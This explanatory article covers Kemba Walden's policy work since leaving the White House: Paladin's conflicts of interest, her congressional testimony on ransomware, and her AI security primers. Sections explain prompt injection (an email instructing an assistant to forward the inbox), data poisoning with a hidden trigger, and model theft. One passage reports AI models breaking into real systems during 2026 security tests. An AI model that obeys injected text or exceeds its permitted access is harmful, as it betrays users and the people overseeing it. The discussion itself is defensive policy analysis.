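# Kemba Walden on AI, cybersecurity and public policy since leaving the White House

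## Walden's move from the White House to the Paladin Global Institute

Kemba Walden is an American lawyer who works on cybersecurity policy and, increasingly, on the security and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). As acting US National Cyber Director from February to November 2023, she led the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity. Since January 2024 she has led the Paladin Global Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm that invests heavily in security companies. In that role she has testified to Congress twice, on ransomware and on foreign cyber threats, and overseen two primers on securing and governing AI systems.

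Walden spent a decade at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where her last post covered election security, financial services and energy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Kemba Walden* page. She then moved to Microsoft, where she started and ran the Digital Crimes Unit's programme against ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In 2022 she joined the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) as its first principal deputy, and she became acting director when Chris Inglis retired in February 2023. She also sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that studied major cyber incidents, including Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and attacks by the Lapsus$ extortion gang.

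### Who defends what

ONCD advises the president, writes national strategy and tries to keep federal agencies to one plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS where Walden last worked, does more hands-on technical work. It helps protect federal networks and helps the owners of critical infrastructure protect theirs. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, finance and telecommunications, whose failure would seriously harm the country.

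Private companies own most of that infrastructure in the United States. A power company runs the equipment an attacker would target and often sees the intrusion first. The government may know who the attacker is, and it can bring prosecutions or pressure a foreign state, but CISA has few powers to compel private companies to act. US cyber policy therefore relies on cooperation, with binding rules in some sectors and persuasion in the rest.

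The National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which Walden helped to write and then launched, called for the United States to "rebalance the responsibility to defend cyberspace", as quoted in *Benchmarking Security Skills* (Madou and Danhieux, 2024). It aimed to shift responsibility from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best placed to reduce the risk, which Madou and Danhieux take to mean software vendors. For example, if a clinic bought a scheduling program with a flaw in it, the clinic had to find out about the flaw, install the fix, and live with the damage if it was slow. Under the strategy, the company that wrote the program should have kept the flaw out.

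"Secure by design" applies the same idea to engineering. Vendors build security into a product from the start instead of leaving it to the customer or adding it later. CISA published guidance under that name in 2023.

Shifting responsibility for software to its vendors also creates customers for companies that sell training, testing, monitoring and proof that a vendor has done enough. Paladin has invested in several of these companies.

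### The institute

Paladin Capital Group dates from 2001 and invests in cybersecurity, AI and other advanced technology. When it launched the institute on 8 January 2024, Paladin Capital Group (2024) said it had backed more than 70 companies since 2008. The institute's mission was to protect critical infrastructure around the world and make people safer online through research, advocacy, policy recommendations and meetings between government and industry. The original mission statement covered only "cyber threats"; the firm has since widened it to include threats from AI and "deep tech". Investment has been part of the mission from the start, and one of the institute's stated jobs is to persuade other venture capitalists to prioritize cybersecurity in their funding.

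The institute operates under Paladin's Strategic Advisory Group, a panel of former officials and other specialists who advise the firm's investment team. Its members include Inglis, Walden's predecessor at ONCD, and former congressman James Langevin. The Record's news report on the launch, *Kemba Walden to helm new Paladin cyber research and advocacy institute*, also lists Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, and Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

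Devin Lynch, also from ONCD, joined as senior director in December 2024. According to an early 2025 version of Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin Global Institute* page, he wrote both versions of the 2023 strategy's implementation plan while at ONCD and led the group of agencies responsible for carrying it out. Walden had launched that strategy, and the first National Cyber Director advises the institute's parent firm.

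The institute has published little. Apart from Walden's two congressional statements, its main publications are a 2024 paper on training software developers, produced with the company Secure Code Warrior, and the two AI primers of June 2025 and June 2026. Much of its other work is bringing people together and public speaking. For example, Walden has appeared at security conferences in Munich and Britain, and she and Lynch discussed the first primer on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

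Walden and Lynch signed the first of the two primers. The second carries only the institute's name, although Hoffman (2026), in *Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI*, credits the pair with leading it. The second primer's proposals therefore represent the institute's position, and probably Walden's, but they are weaker evidence of her own views than her signed testimony.

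### Other posts

Walden holds several other positions related to cyber or AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology lists her as a co-chair of its Ransomware Task Force. She is also on the board of advisers of the cyber and technology centre at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, according to FDD's *Kemba Walden* page. The Aspen Institute made her a co-chair of its US Cybersecurity Group in February 2024, according to Aspen Digital's *U.S. & Global Cybersecurity Groups Announce New Leaders* (2024).

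Paladin's own biography of Walden, on the current version of Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin Global Institute* page, lists several further posts. It lists her as co-chair of the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Commission on AI and chair of the governance committee of the Cyber AB, the body that accredits assessors for the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification of contractors. It also lists her as a member of the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity council and of the board of Endgame Systems, where she chairs the government security committee. Elastic, the parent of Endgame Systems, describes it as a consultancy for government agencies with heightened security needs.

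### What Paladin stands to gain

A venture capital firm makes money when the companies it part-owns become more valuable, and security companies tend to become more valuable when their customers have to buy more security. Paladin writes that it founded the institute to bring "the private capital perspective" into technology policy, and that the institute extends the firm's "information advantage". For an investor, that means knowing earlier or better than rivals where a market is going.

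The institute's recommendations would enlarge some of the markets in which Paladin invests. *The Governance Layer* (2026), the institute's second primer, proposes certification of high-risk AI models before release, audits of AI applications, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and mandatory reporting of incidents. Paladin Capital Group's *Our Portfolio*, a partial list of its investments over the years, includes Bugcrowd, which sells outsourced security testing, and Trustwave, which sells compliance management. A newer investment, in Dam Secure, fits the AI proposals more closely. Paladin led a $4 million funding round for the start-up, which deals with security flaws in AI-generated code, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Dam Secure Raises $4M to Secure AI-Generated Code for Enterprises*.

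All this establishes a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it. One place to look for evidence is the primers' reviewers. *The AI Tech Stack* (Walden and Lynch, 2025) lists nine reviewers in its acknowledgements without giving their affiliations. One is Eric Wengrowski, the chief executive of Steg.AI, which makes invisible watermarks that let a company trace and authenticate its images. Paladin led Steg.AI's $5 million round in August 2023, and Paladin's chief investment officer, Christopher Steed, joined the board (Paladin Capital Group, *Steg.AI raises $5M to protect digital IP from deep-fakes and misinformation*, 2023). Paladin still lists Steg.AI as a current investment. A reader would have had to look up Wengrowski's name to learn that the head of a Paladin-backed company had reviewed the paper.

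Three more of the nine have ties to Paladin Capital Group itself. Its *Strategic Advisory Group* page lists Inglis, Martin and David Hoffman, a technology policy specialist at Duke University, as advisers, and the firm also gives Martin the title of managing director. The firm's announcement of the primer, *New paper clarifies emerging AI ecosystem at critical time in technology’s development*, identified Inglis and Martin by their former government posts.

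At least two of the second primer's seven reviewers, Martin and Florence Mottay, are also Paladin advisers. Hoffman's article welcomes that primer as arriving "at the right moment", but Hoffman has a connection to the firm too, so the article is not an outside endorsement.

Ben Colman, who also reviewed the first primer, runs Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting deepfakes. He has a commercial interest in AI security, as many competent reviewers of such a paper would, but unlike Wengrowski he has no visible financial link to Paladin. Paladin is not among the investors that Reality Defender (2023) named for its first large funding round, nor among those named in Biometric Update's *Reality Defender expands series A to $33M, integrated by Accenture*, which covers the round's extension.

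Review by people with a stake in the outcome is ordinary in technical policy, because those who know a subject usually work in it. A recommendation that favored a reviewer's product would count against the primer, but the first primer has none. Walden and Lynch list deepfakes once, in a table of risks, and never mention Steg.AI or watermarking. They recommend generic protections such as encryption and access controls, along with public standards from bodies like the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also prefer standards written by industry to rigid regulation, even though regulation could force customers to buy sooner. In the second primer, the institute does want developers to trace provenance, the origin and history of data and models, and Steg.AI uses the same word for its own product. But the overlap is loose, because the institute is mostly concerned with what goes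 into a model, while Steg.AI marks finished images. Wengrowski is also not among that primer's reviewers.

The paper with Secure Code Warrior, a company that trains programmers to write secure code, is a harder case. Paladin Capital Group first invested in the company in August 2018, according to the firm's *Secure Code Warrior* page, and led its $50 million round in July 2023 (Secure Code Warrior, 2023). Fifteen months later the company's co-founders, Matias Madou and Pieter Danhieux, published *Benchmarking Security Skills*, which credits Walden and Inglis as contributors.

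Madou and Danhieux start from the 2023 strategy, which Walden helped write, and CISA's guidance. They argue that companies must show regulators that their developers have security skills, and recommend measuring those skills with a benchmark such as Trust Score, which Secure Code Warrior sells and the paper advertises at the end. They also estimate that under 4% of the world's developers are in security training, compare that number of developers with the size of other security markets, and conclude that their own field is underrepresented.

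The evidence that the training works is suggestive at best. The main figure is a 47% to 53% fall in vulnerabilities at companies with more than 7,000 developers in a programme. Across all the case studies, the reduction ranged from 22% to 84%. Customers calculated these results themselves and reported them to Secure Code Warrior. Some compared trained developers with untrained ones. Others scanned their code before and after about a year of training, which cannot separate the effect of the training from that of other changes during the year.

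Madou and Danhieux identify Walden as president of the Paladin Global Institute and Inglis as an adviser to Paladin Capital Group, but do not mention that Paladin has a stake in Secure Code Warrior. The company's press release, *Critical Infrastructure Industries Making Progress on Secure-by-Design Developer Readiness* (2024), also omits the stake. It presents the analysis as a collaboration with the institute and quotes Walden calling for more training and for benchmarks. Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, was lending her name to research that promotes a product sold by a company in which her employer had invested.

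To the institute's credit, its affiliation with Paladin is public. Paladin announced it in the first line of the launch release and hosts the institute's pages on its own website, and anyone can look up the investments and advisers described in the preceding paragraphs. But the note about the institute in both primers gives its mission without mentioning that a venture capital firm set it up. A congressional aide who received only the PDF could easily take "Paladin Global Institute" for an independent think tank.

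Stricter requirements do not help all of Paladin's investments, either. Certification and audits cost money, and those costs are a greater burden on young companies that build AI products than on large ones. Paladin also funds some of these young companies.

The dates also make it less likely that Walden took up these views because Paladin pays her. She was already promoting the shift of responsibility to vendors while at the White House in March 2023, ten months before the institute existed. Paladin had reached a similar position on its own. When it first invested in the training company Secure Code Warrior in 2018, Paladin principal Mourad Yesayan said in a statement published by the company that there should be more demand on companies to make applications "secure by design". No document shows a portfolio company changing one of the institute's recommendations. It is more likely that Paladin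 hired someone who already agreed with it. In that case her views are sincere, but the firm's decision to fund them is not evidence that they are right or wrong.

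## Testimony to Congress on ransomware and foreign cyber threats

Walden testified in the House on ransomware in April 2024 and on foreign cyber threats in January 2025. Both of her written statements describe the institute as "a think tank", and the second doesn't mention the venture capital firm behind it. The chairman's introduction at the second hearing hinted at that connection by describing the institute as bringing a private capital perspective to technology policy. Walden told members at that hearing that she was speaking in a personal capacity.

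### How ransomware makes money

In the statement for the second hearing, Walden (2025) described ransomware as a business that prices its demands carefully. After breaking into a network, attackers may read the victim's accounts and insurance policy and look up the penalties for a data breach, so they know roughly what the victim can pay and what refusing would cost. They then encrypt the systems and demand what they regard as the "optimal" ransom. Many also steal the data and threaten to publish it, a tactic known as double extortion, which gives even victims with good backups a reason to pay.

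Ransomware criminals often divide the work. Some develop the ransomware and rent it out, while others break into networks and sell the access. In one case Walden described, an intruder inside an IT provider planned to sell access to an affiliate of a ransomware gang, who would then have attacked the provider's customers, including more than 600 large financial institutions. A technology company intercepted the attack. Walden used the case to argue for cooperation between companies and the FBI, but she named neither the IT provider nor the technology company, so outsiders cannot check her account.

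The ransom can be a small part of an attack's cost. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom after the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Calls for Proactive Policies to Combat Security Breaches* (2024). The attack had already cost the company $872 million when it reported first-quarter results, and executives projected a total of up to $1.6 billion.

The figures Walden cited cover much more than ransomware. She gave an FBI figure of over $12 billion in potential losses in 2023, which includes investment scams and other fraud. She also cited the Government Accountability Office for an estimate that "cyber fraud" costs the federal government $223 billion to $521 billion a year, but the office's published range was $233 billion to $521 billion and covered fraud of every kind.

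### Whether to ban ransom payments

A ban on ransom payments, one way to end the ransomware business, came up at the April 2024 hearing before a House Financial Services subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Kemba Walden* (2024), Walden identified herself as co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force's working group on disruption. The other witnesses came from Chainalysis, Palo Alto Networks and the Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the task force, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Held for Ransom* (2024).

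Walden wants to ban ransom payments eventually, but only after critical infrastructure becomes more resilient. CyberScoop's *Ex-White House cyber official says ransomware payment ban is a ways off* reported that she called a ban "the North Star". MeriTalk's *Ban on Ransom Payments Needs More Work, Walden Tells Hill* reported that she told the subcommittee a ban would not stop the hackers and, if imposed immediately, could bankrupt small and medium-sized businesses.

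Her caution is reasonable, because a ban on ransom payments might force a clinic without working backups to choose between breaking the law and closing. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who testified alongside her in January 2025, said most small health care facilities could survive only about five or six weeks of a ransomware attack. But clinics without working backups are also the least able to pay for better security, so Walden's condition for a ban could take a very long time to meet. Montgomery suggested a shared pool of security chiefs, each giving about ten days of help to a hospital that could not afford its own full-time chief at $400,000 a year.

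In her January 2025 statement, Walden called for sustained investment in operations against ransomware gangs and did not mention a ban on ransom payments. Two other witnesses offered evidence that such operations work. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that operations in 2024 against the LockBit gang and other criminal networks had sharply reduced spam and bot activity, and he wanted five or ten times as many. Brandon Wales, a former executive director of CISA now at the security company SentinelOne, said the LockBit operation had shown that the gang could not be trusted to delete stolen data after a victim paid, which gives victims less reason to pay without punishing them.

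### What Walden asked for in January 2025

The second hearing took place on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump's inauguration. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Unconstrained Actors* (2025), the official transcript, also includes the witnesses' written answers to later questions, except for Meyers's, which had not arrived in time for publication. Montgomery runs the centre at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that Walden advises, so the two already knew each other.

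Walden asked members to focus on two Chinese campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, hackers hid inside American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a future conflict, such as one over Taiwan. In Salt Typhoon, they spied on telecommunications networks. She also warned about North Koreans who use stolen American identities to get remote IT jobs. Meyers said CrowdStrike had responded to 304 incidents involving one North Korean group in 2024, and nearly 40% of them were insider operations.

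Walden made eleven recommendations in her written statement. She acknowledged that some came from the Aspen Institute's US Cybersecurity Group, which she co-chairs, but did not say which. The transcript includes the group's paper for the new administration, and comparing it with her statement shows the overlap.

| Subject | What Walden asked for | Wording shared with the Aspen paper |
|---|---|---|
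| Measuring progress | Data on which cyber rules and programmes work | Nearly all |
| Information sharing | Renewal of the 2015 law and a clearer definition of "defensive measures" | The opening passage, on offence and joint pursuit of attackers |
| Regulation | One set of minimum requirements across sectors | The heading and part of one sentence |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | A permanent, independent board with subpoena power | None |
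| Workforce | More scholarships, internships and placements | None |
| Old technology | Replacement of unsupported systems | None |
| Resilience | Automated recovery and faster detection | None |
| Critical infrastructure | Secure-by-design principles and better supply-chain standards | None |
| AI for defence | Pilots, datasets and research | None |
| Threat detection | Stronger CISA powers to hunt for intruders on federal networks | None |
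| Identity | Digital proof of identity and logins that resist phishing | None |

The most aggressive language in her statement comes from Aspen. Both documents include the line "Everything from defensive measures to offensive operations should be on the table" and the call for government and companies to hunt "crooks, spies, and terrorists" together. Walden endorsed those lines by repeating them, but a group wrote them to appeal to a new Republican administration. She left out Aspen's first recommendation, in which Aspen complained of redundancy among the White House's cyber offices, one of which she had run.

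### Sharing information with companies

Walden most urgently asked Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA), which was due to expire that September. A company that discovers an attack can warn others by sharing technical clues, such as the address of the attacker's server. Its lawyers may object that sharing with competitors could break antitrust law, or that anything given to the government could become public. The act protects companies from both risks when they share for a cybersecurity purpose, a protection Walden called CISA's "superpower".

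All four witnesses supported information sharing. Wales argued that some companies would share without the law but many would not, because they could not rule out a lawsuit. Montgomery said CISA's existing collaboration with industry amounted to "a slack channel". He wanted stronger protections than the original act gave, and a system that passed on warnings in real time.

Walden also wanted Congress to define "defensive measures" more precisely, so that companies could tell proactive defence from "hacking back", or breaking into an attacker's systems. In her oral statement she said she wanted "the most proactive defensive approach possible", which suggests she wanted companies to have more freedom, but she did not say where the line should fall. Representative Josh Brecheen proposed going much further, by licensing companies to hack back as governments once licensed privateers. Walden did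 not answer, but Montgomery preferred a larger military cyber force and Meyers warned of collateral damage.

Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, as Walden had warned it might, and revived it temporarily that November.

### One baseline for regulation

Walden's case for simpler regulation drew on a consultation that ONCD ran under her leadership. Businesses from 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors said compliance was hampering their security work. One industry group reported that chief information security officers spent 30% to 50% of their time on it. These complaints come from regulated companies, which have an interest in lighter rules, though Montgomery and Wales also wanted overlapping rules streamlined.

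Walden backed a bill from Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford and Representative Clay Higgins. Under the bill, the National Cyber Director would have brought regulators together to agree on minimum requirements for all sectors, and a company would have had to prove only once that it met them. Higgins told her at the hearing that he was reintroducing the bill.

Higgins presented the bill mainly as a way to save companies time and money. In her answer to him, Walden said she also wanted to raise the minimum standard. She said some sectors, such as finance, are already heavily regulated, while others fall short and are the most vulnerable. For a poorly protected sector, "harmonisation" in her sense would therefore mean more regulation, whereas the Aspen paper says only that there are too many rules.

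Wales was blunter in his written answers, arguing that Salt Typhoon had shown that voluntary compliance was not enough and calling for stronger regulation of telecommunications companies and their suppliers. In her answer about the same attack, Walden recommended finding out which weaknesses the hackers had used.

### CISA and the question of who is in charge

The new administration's nominee for Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, had said she wanted a smaller CISA. When a member asked whether any witness agreed, none spoke up. Walden called the agency "absolutely essential". She pointed out that it can already give technical help to anyone who asks, and wanted the law to clarify when it can do so abroad, since digital infrastructure crosses borders.

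She also wanted CISA to have quicker access to other federal agencies' security data so it could spot intruders on their networks. Wales said an executive order signed the previous week already required agencies to provide such data, and he was not sure a new law was necessary.

The witnesses disagreed more sharply about which agency should lead during an attack. Representative Morgan Luttrell said a nursing home in his district called for help after an attack, but CISA and the FBI argued over who was in charge and the home got no results. Montgomery said one agency must lead and it should be CISA. Wales disagreed. He said no single agency has all the powers required, because CISA helps victims recover, the FBI pursues the attacker and intelligence agencies track hackers overseas. He thought the agencies were coordinating better than ever.

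Walden didn't take a clear side. Asked to grade the government's response to Salt Typhoon, she called it "adequate and appropriate", though she noted that she had left government before it came to light. But the first theme of her recommendations was "clarifying roles and responsibilities", and she later told another member that the government's failure had been a lack of coordination. Her proposals clarify what companies should do much more than which agency should lead.

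### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, on which Walden had served, was investigating Salt Typhoon when the new administration took office. At the hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the non-government members of its advisory committees, including this board. He feared that the investigation would be delayed and accused the president of trying to fill the board with loyalists.

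Walden asked Congress to establish the board in law, with full-time members, its own technical staff and subpoena power. She argued that independence would make its findings more credible. The dismissals strengthened her case, since a new administration would find it harder to remove the members of a board set up by Congress. In her later written answers, she called for "reinstating" the board's work so it could produce recommendations on telecommunications security.

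### The cyber workforce

Chairman Mark Green called the workforce shortage the country's greatest cyber problem and put it at 500,000 unfilled jobs. Walden wanted to expand existing federal programmes, fund more internships and apprenticeships for students with or without degrees, and offer cyber professionals incentives to work in places such as hospitals and water systems.

The main federal scholarship scheme, which Walden wanted to expand, pays for students' degrees in return for government service. It produces about 450 graduates a year, according to Montgomery, who helped create it. Even ten times as many would barely affect the total. Directing people to hospitals and water systems is more promising, because a single specialist can make a large difference to an organisation that has none. Meyers suggested using AI to help junior analysts do more senior work.

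### Written answers on elections, cables and food benefits

Green asked Walden, Montgomery and Wales whether the United States had deterred interference in the 2024 election. Walden said yes, crediting "deterrence through defense". Montgomery agreed that the country had thwarted its adversaries, but thought the weak response to Iran had probably emboldened it. Wales said the country had failed to deter attempts to influence voters, though it had arguably deterred technical attacks on voting itself. His distinction is more convincing than Walden's answer, because she had just told Green that Iran was still trying to compromise election systems and getting better at it. This suggests that the defences worked but did not deter Iran.

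In her other answers, Walden wrote that only 2 of the world's 60 cable-laying ships are registered and owned by an American entity, so the United States would struggle to repair undersea cables after an attack. She wanted Congress to fund more than the two vessels in the existing security fleet and cited a recommendation of six.

Representative Gabe Evans asked how criminals steal government benefits. Montgomery and Wales gave general answers about phishing and poor security. Walden explained that many states still issue food-benefit cards without the chips used in bank cards, relying on magnetic strips that thieves can easily copy. Federal reimbursement for victims had expired in December 2024. She pointed to a bill that would improve the cards' security.

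### AI in the January testimony

AI was a minor subject in Walden's January testimony, and she treated it mostly as a tool for defenders. In her one recommendation on AI, she asked the government to fund trials in critical infrastructure, large labelled datasets for research, and studies of how analysts and AI can work together. She said little about protecting AI systems themselves. Montgomery opposed heavy regulation of AI companies but wanted to require strong security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that foreign governments could not easily steal them.

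Green's last written question to Walden was whether defenders had the upper hand with AI. She said yes and described six kinds of product, from automated threat detection to digital watermarks. But she did not compare them with what attackers can do, so her answer does not show who is ahead. In her answer about Iran, she had predicted that AI would help make attacks larger and more sophisticated.

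Her footnotes named a company as an example of each product. One was Steg.AI, the watermarking company that Paladin backs. Two others, Expel and Embed Security, appear in the news list on Paladin Capital Group's page for the institute. Walden did not tell the committee about Paladin's stake in Steg.AI. She ended the answer by urging that the federal government be able to "invest in, buy, and distribute" such products. This conflict of interest is more serious than any in the AI primers, because she recommended to Congress that the government buy a type of product while citing a company her employer had funded.

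## The five-layer account of AI security

In her January 2025 testimony, Walden treated AI mainly as a tool for defenders. That June, she and Lynch wrote about protecting AI systems themselves in *The AI Tech Stack*, a 15-page primer for policymakers and cybersecurity staff. In Paladin Global Institute's announcement, Walden called the primer a "digestible way" to understand AI. Lynch said it would help policymakers tailor their rules to the parts of an AI system.

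### From three parts to five layers

Walden and Lynch start from the "AI triad", which Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set out in 2020. He summed it up this way: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad works well for questions about national power. For example, a government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme can restrict the rival's chip purchases.

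Walden and Lynch find the triad insufficient now that businesses and infrastructure operators use AI every day. It leaves out the software people use to reach a model and the rules for using it. Suppose a bank's chatbot shows one customer another customer's balance. The algorithm, chips and data may all be working as intended, and the fault may be in what the bank allowed the chatbot to look up.

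They therefore keep the triad's parts as the model, infrastructure and data layers, and add application and governance layers. They reviewed existing versions of the AI stack and adapted the idea for policymakers. Most of the dozen versions they cite come from companies that sell AI products or services, such as Intel, IBM and MongoDB.

### The risks in each layer

| Layer | What it contains | Main risks | Protections |
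|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The material from which a model learns | Data poisoning, privacy violations | Encryption, access controls, masking of sensitive details |
| Model | The trained algorithms | Theft, deceptive inputs, recovery of private training data | Access controls, firewalls, security for connected devices and software |
| Infrastructure | Data centres, chips, networks, energy | Physical attack, unauthorised access, hijacked computing power, supply-chain disruption | Established security standards, supply-chain management, secure energy |
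| Application | Chatbots, dashboards and other interfaces | Prompt injection, abuse of software connections | Filtering of inputs, monitoring, limits on each user's access |
| Governance | Protocols, principles, policies and laws | Superintelligence, rogue agents, AI sentience, compliance failures | Adaptable standards written by industry |

Data poisoning means planting false or misleading examples in the data a model learns from. A poisoned model can work normally and fail only in a situation the attacker chose, so ordinary use may not reveal the problem.

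A thief can steal a model by breaking into a server and copying the weights, or by sending the model a great many questions and training a copy on the answers. Firewalls help against break-ins but do little about the second method, because the questions look like normal use. To stop it, a company has to watch or limit how much each customer asks.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an attacker might email an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. An assistant that summarises the inbox may obey, because a language model receives its user's instructions and the emails as one stream of text. Walden and Lynch recommend filtering inputs, but attackers can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through. They also recommend limiting access, which is more dependable because an assistant without permission to send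 email cannot forward the inbox.

For applications, they also direct readers to the OWASP Top Ten, a well-known list of security flaws, but their link leads to the list for ordinary web applications. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes a separate list for applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top.

### What Walden and Lynch argue

Walden and Lynch mainly argue that failures spread between layers. Poisoned data can corrupt a model, which then behaves unpredictably in an application and harms the public. Weak infrastructure can let a thief steal the model. They therefore want policymakers and security leaders to consider the whole system instead of protecting each layer separately.

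They would secure data first and models second. Bad data damages everything that depends on it, and models attract criminals and foreign spies because they are valuable. They consider infrastructure essential too, but many organisations already benefit from the strong security of cloud companies.

Infrastructure also links AI security to international rivalry, because AI needs advanced chips and a great deal of power. Walden and Lynch want the United States to become independent in semiconductors and secure its energy supply as it competes with China. The introduction to their July podcast about the primer, CSIS's *AI Competition and Security* (2025), quotes an unnamed speaker on the "tangled mess" around both securing infrastructure and competing for its components.

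Walden and Lynch separate AI security, which means defending systems against cyber threats and espionage, from "responsible AI", which means working toward fairness, transparency and accountability. The distinction is useful because a hiring program can be secure against hackers and still reject women unfairly. But their risk table blurs it by including bias and "hallucinated outputs", or false answers that a model makes up, both of which can occur without an attacker.

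They call governance the least mature layer and want to move it "beyond rigid regulation" to standards that industry writes and revises as AI changes. Such standards could work across borders and would be less likely than a law to go out of date. They would model these standards on internet protocols such as HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes for traffic.

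These examples support only half of the argument, because industry wrote standards that people adopted, but security often came late. BGP spread around the world, but its designers gave it no way to check whether a network was entitled to the traffic it claimed, and operators have spent decades adding checks. DNSSEC, another of the examples, is a security extension that engineers added to the internet's address system years after that system came into use. Walden and Lynch complain elsewhere in the primer that many earlier protections were "bolted on years later".

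Their evidence for the benefits of shared standards is also weak. They claim that such standards would promote international adoption, and cite a Guardian article about American companies securing AI deals as President Trump toured the Gulf. Those deals show demand for American AI, but not for shared security standards. A year later, the institute's second primer gave government a much larger role.

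### An illustration: the water utility

In this invented case, a water utility buys an AI assistant that advises its operators on chlorine, which kills bacteria in drinking water. The vendor trained the assistant on an archive of sensor readings and repair notes from many utilities, but someone with a contractor's login had already added thousands of false notes to it. In each one, chlorine appeared to drop after a certain pump alarm, and the engineer blamed a faulty sensor.

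The assistant works well for months. Then the pump alarm sounds and the chlorine level actually drops. The operator follows the assistant's advice to replace the sensor and leave the dose alone, so poorly disinfected water flows to people's homes.

At the data layer, access controls could have stopped the attack by letting the contractor read the archive but not add to it. Encryption and masking, the other protections that Walden and Lynch list for data, would not have helped, because they hide data from unauthorized readers. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* suggests checking data sources with cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering. But if the contractor's notes entered the archive before anyone signed it, the signature would be valid even though the notes were false, so the vendor would also have to compare the notes with laboratory tests of the water.

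After training, the false lesson is part of the model, so firewalls don't help because the attacker no longer has to break in. Testing could reveal the fault only if testers happened to combine low chlorine with that particular alarm. Walden and Lynch do not list testing among their protections for models, though the second primer calls for it.

The infrastructure works as it should, but its design can limit the harm. If the assistant's servers have no connection to the chlorine pumps, the assistant can give bad advice but cannot itself change the dose. At the application layer, filtering would miss the problem because the operator asked an innocent question. Monitoring could catch it by comparing the assistant's advice with readings from a second chlorine sensor.

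At the governance layer, the utility could require operators to test the water by hand before dismissing a low reading. That rule would have prevented the harm even if nobody found the false notes. If the utility also had to report the incident, the vendor could warn its other customers.

The case also shows a problem with putting data and models first. That order makes sense for the vendor, but a utility that buys a finished assistant controls neither layer. It can do more by limiting what the assistant is connected to and by deciding when its staff must check the advice.

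### What the framework leaves out

The framework is most useful as a checklist and a shared vocabulary. An engineer and a lawyer may mean different things by "securing AI", and the layers help them specify which part they are discussing. Walden and Lynch want policymakers, investors and security staff to "use the same words".

They compare their stack to the Open Systems Interconnection model, which divides network communication into seven layers. Each layer has a defined job, so engineers can often replace one without redesigning the rest. The AI layers overlap much more. For example, infrastructure stores the data, trains the model and runs the application. People can use the layers to help find a fault, but not to determine who is responsible for it.

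Walden and Lynch report no measurements of how often these attacks happen, how much damage they do or how well the protections work, and they do not rank the risks by likelihood. A company that can afford only one improvement cannot tell from their table whether to prepare for prompt injection or for a physical attack on a data centre. Prompt injection is far more likely for most companies, since anyone who can send an email can try it.

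The governance row is the weakest part of the table. It lists superintelligence, rogue agents and AI sentience alongside compliance failures, without defining or analysing any of them. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and a rogue agent is a system that acts outside its instructions. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, and it is not clear why that would be a security risk.

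Rogue agents deserved more attention. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that several companies' models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, got into real systems while undergoing security tests in the summer of 2026. Google and Meta models did so too. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better training at the model layer, tighter permissions at the application layer and stronger barriers around tests at the infrastructure layer can all reduce this risk. Walden and Lynch list rogue agents only under governance, so they pass over the most practical protections. The exposed credentials also show that ordinary infrastructure security still needs a lot of work.

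### Artificial general intelligence and cyber defence

In October 2025 Walden turned to AI as a weapon in a World Economic Forum article, *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*. She wrote it with Chua Kuan Seah, deputy chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, and Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as humans, but acknowledge that this definition is a "moving target". They describe current AI tools as responding only when prompted, and expect AGI to start actions and pursue goals without direct supervision.

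They argue that attackers already have an advantage because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must protect every weak point. AGI could increase that advantage by linking the stages of an attack, making thousands of attempts with little effort and finishing in hours work that once took weeks. It could also run whole campaigns. In their example, a data breach coincides with disinformation and supply chain disruption, so defenders face several crises at once.

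AGI could help defenders too. Walden and her co-authors cite studies in which AI systems were often better at defensive tasks, such as patching software, than at developing attacks. They suggest that organisations could cut the time to install patches from months to days. They think the outcome depends on which side adopts the technology faster, and they worry that bureaucracy, old systems and fear of risk slow defenders down.

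They advise policymakers to learn how AI works, companies to secure every layer of the AI tech stack now, and countries to agree on common standards and help smaller states build skills. Some of this advice comes from the June primer, including a sentence on security standards as a "common language" that the article repeats word for word. The primer focuses on keeping American leadership in AI, while the article calls for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Chua, whose agency's guidelines the article recommends, may have influenced this change.

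### The UK test of December 2026

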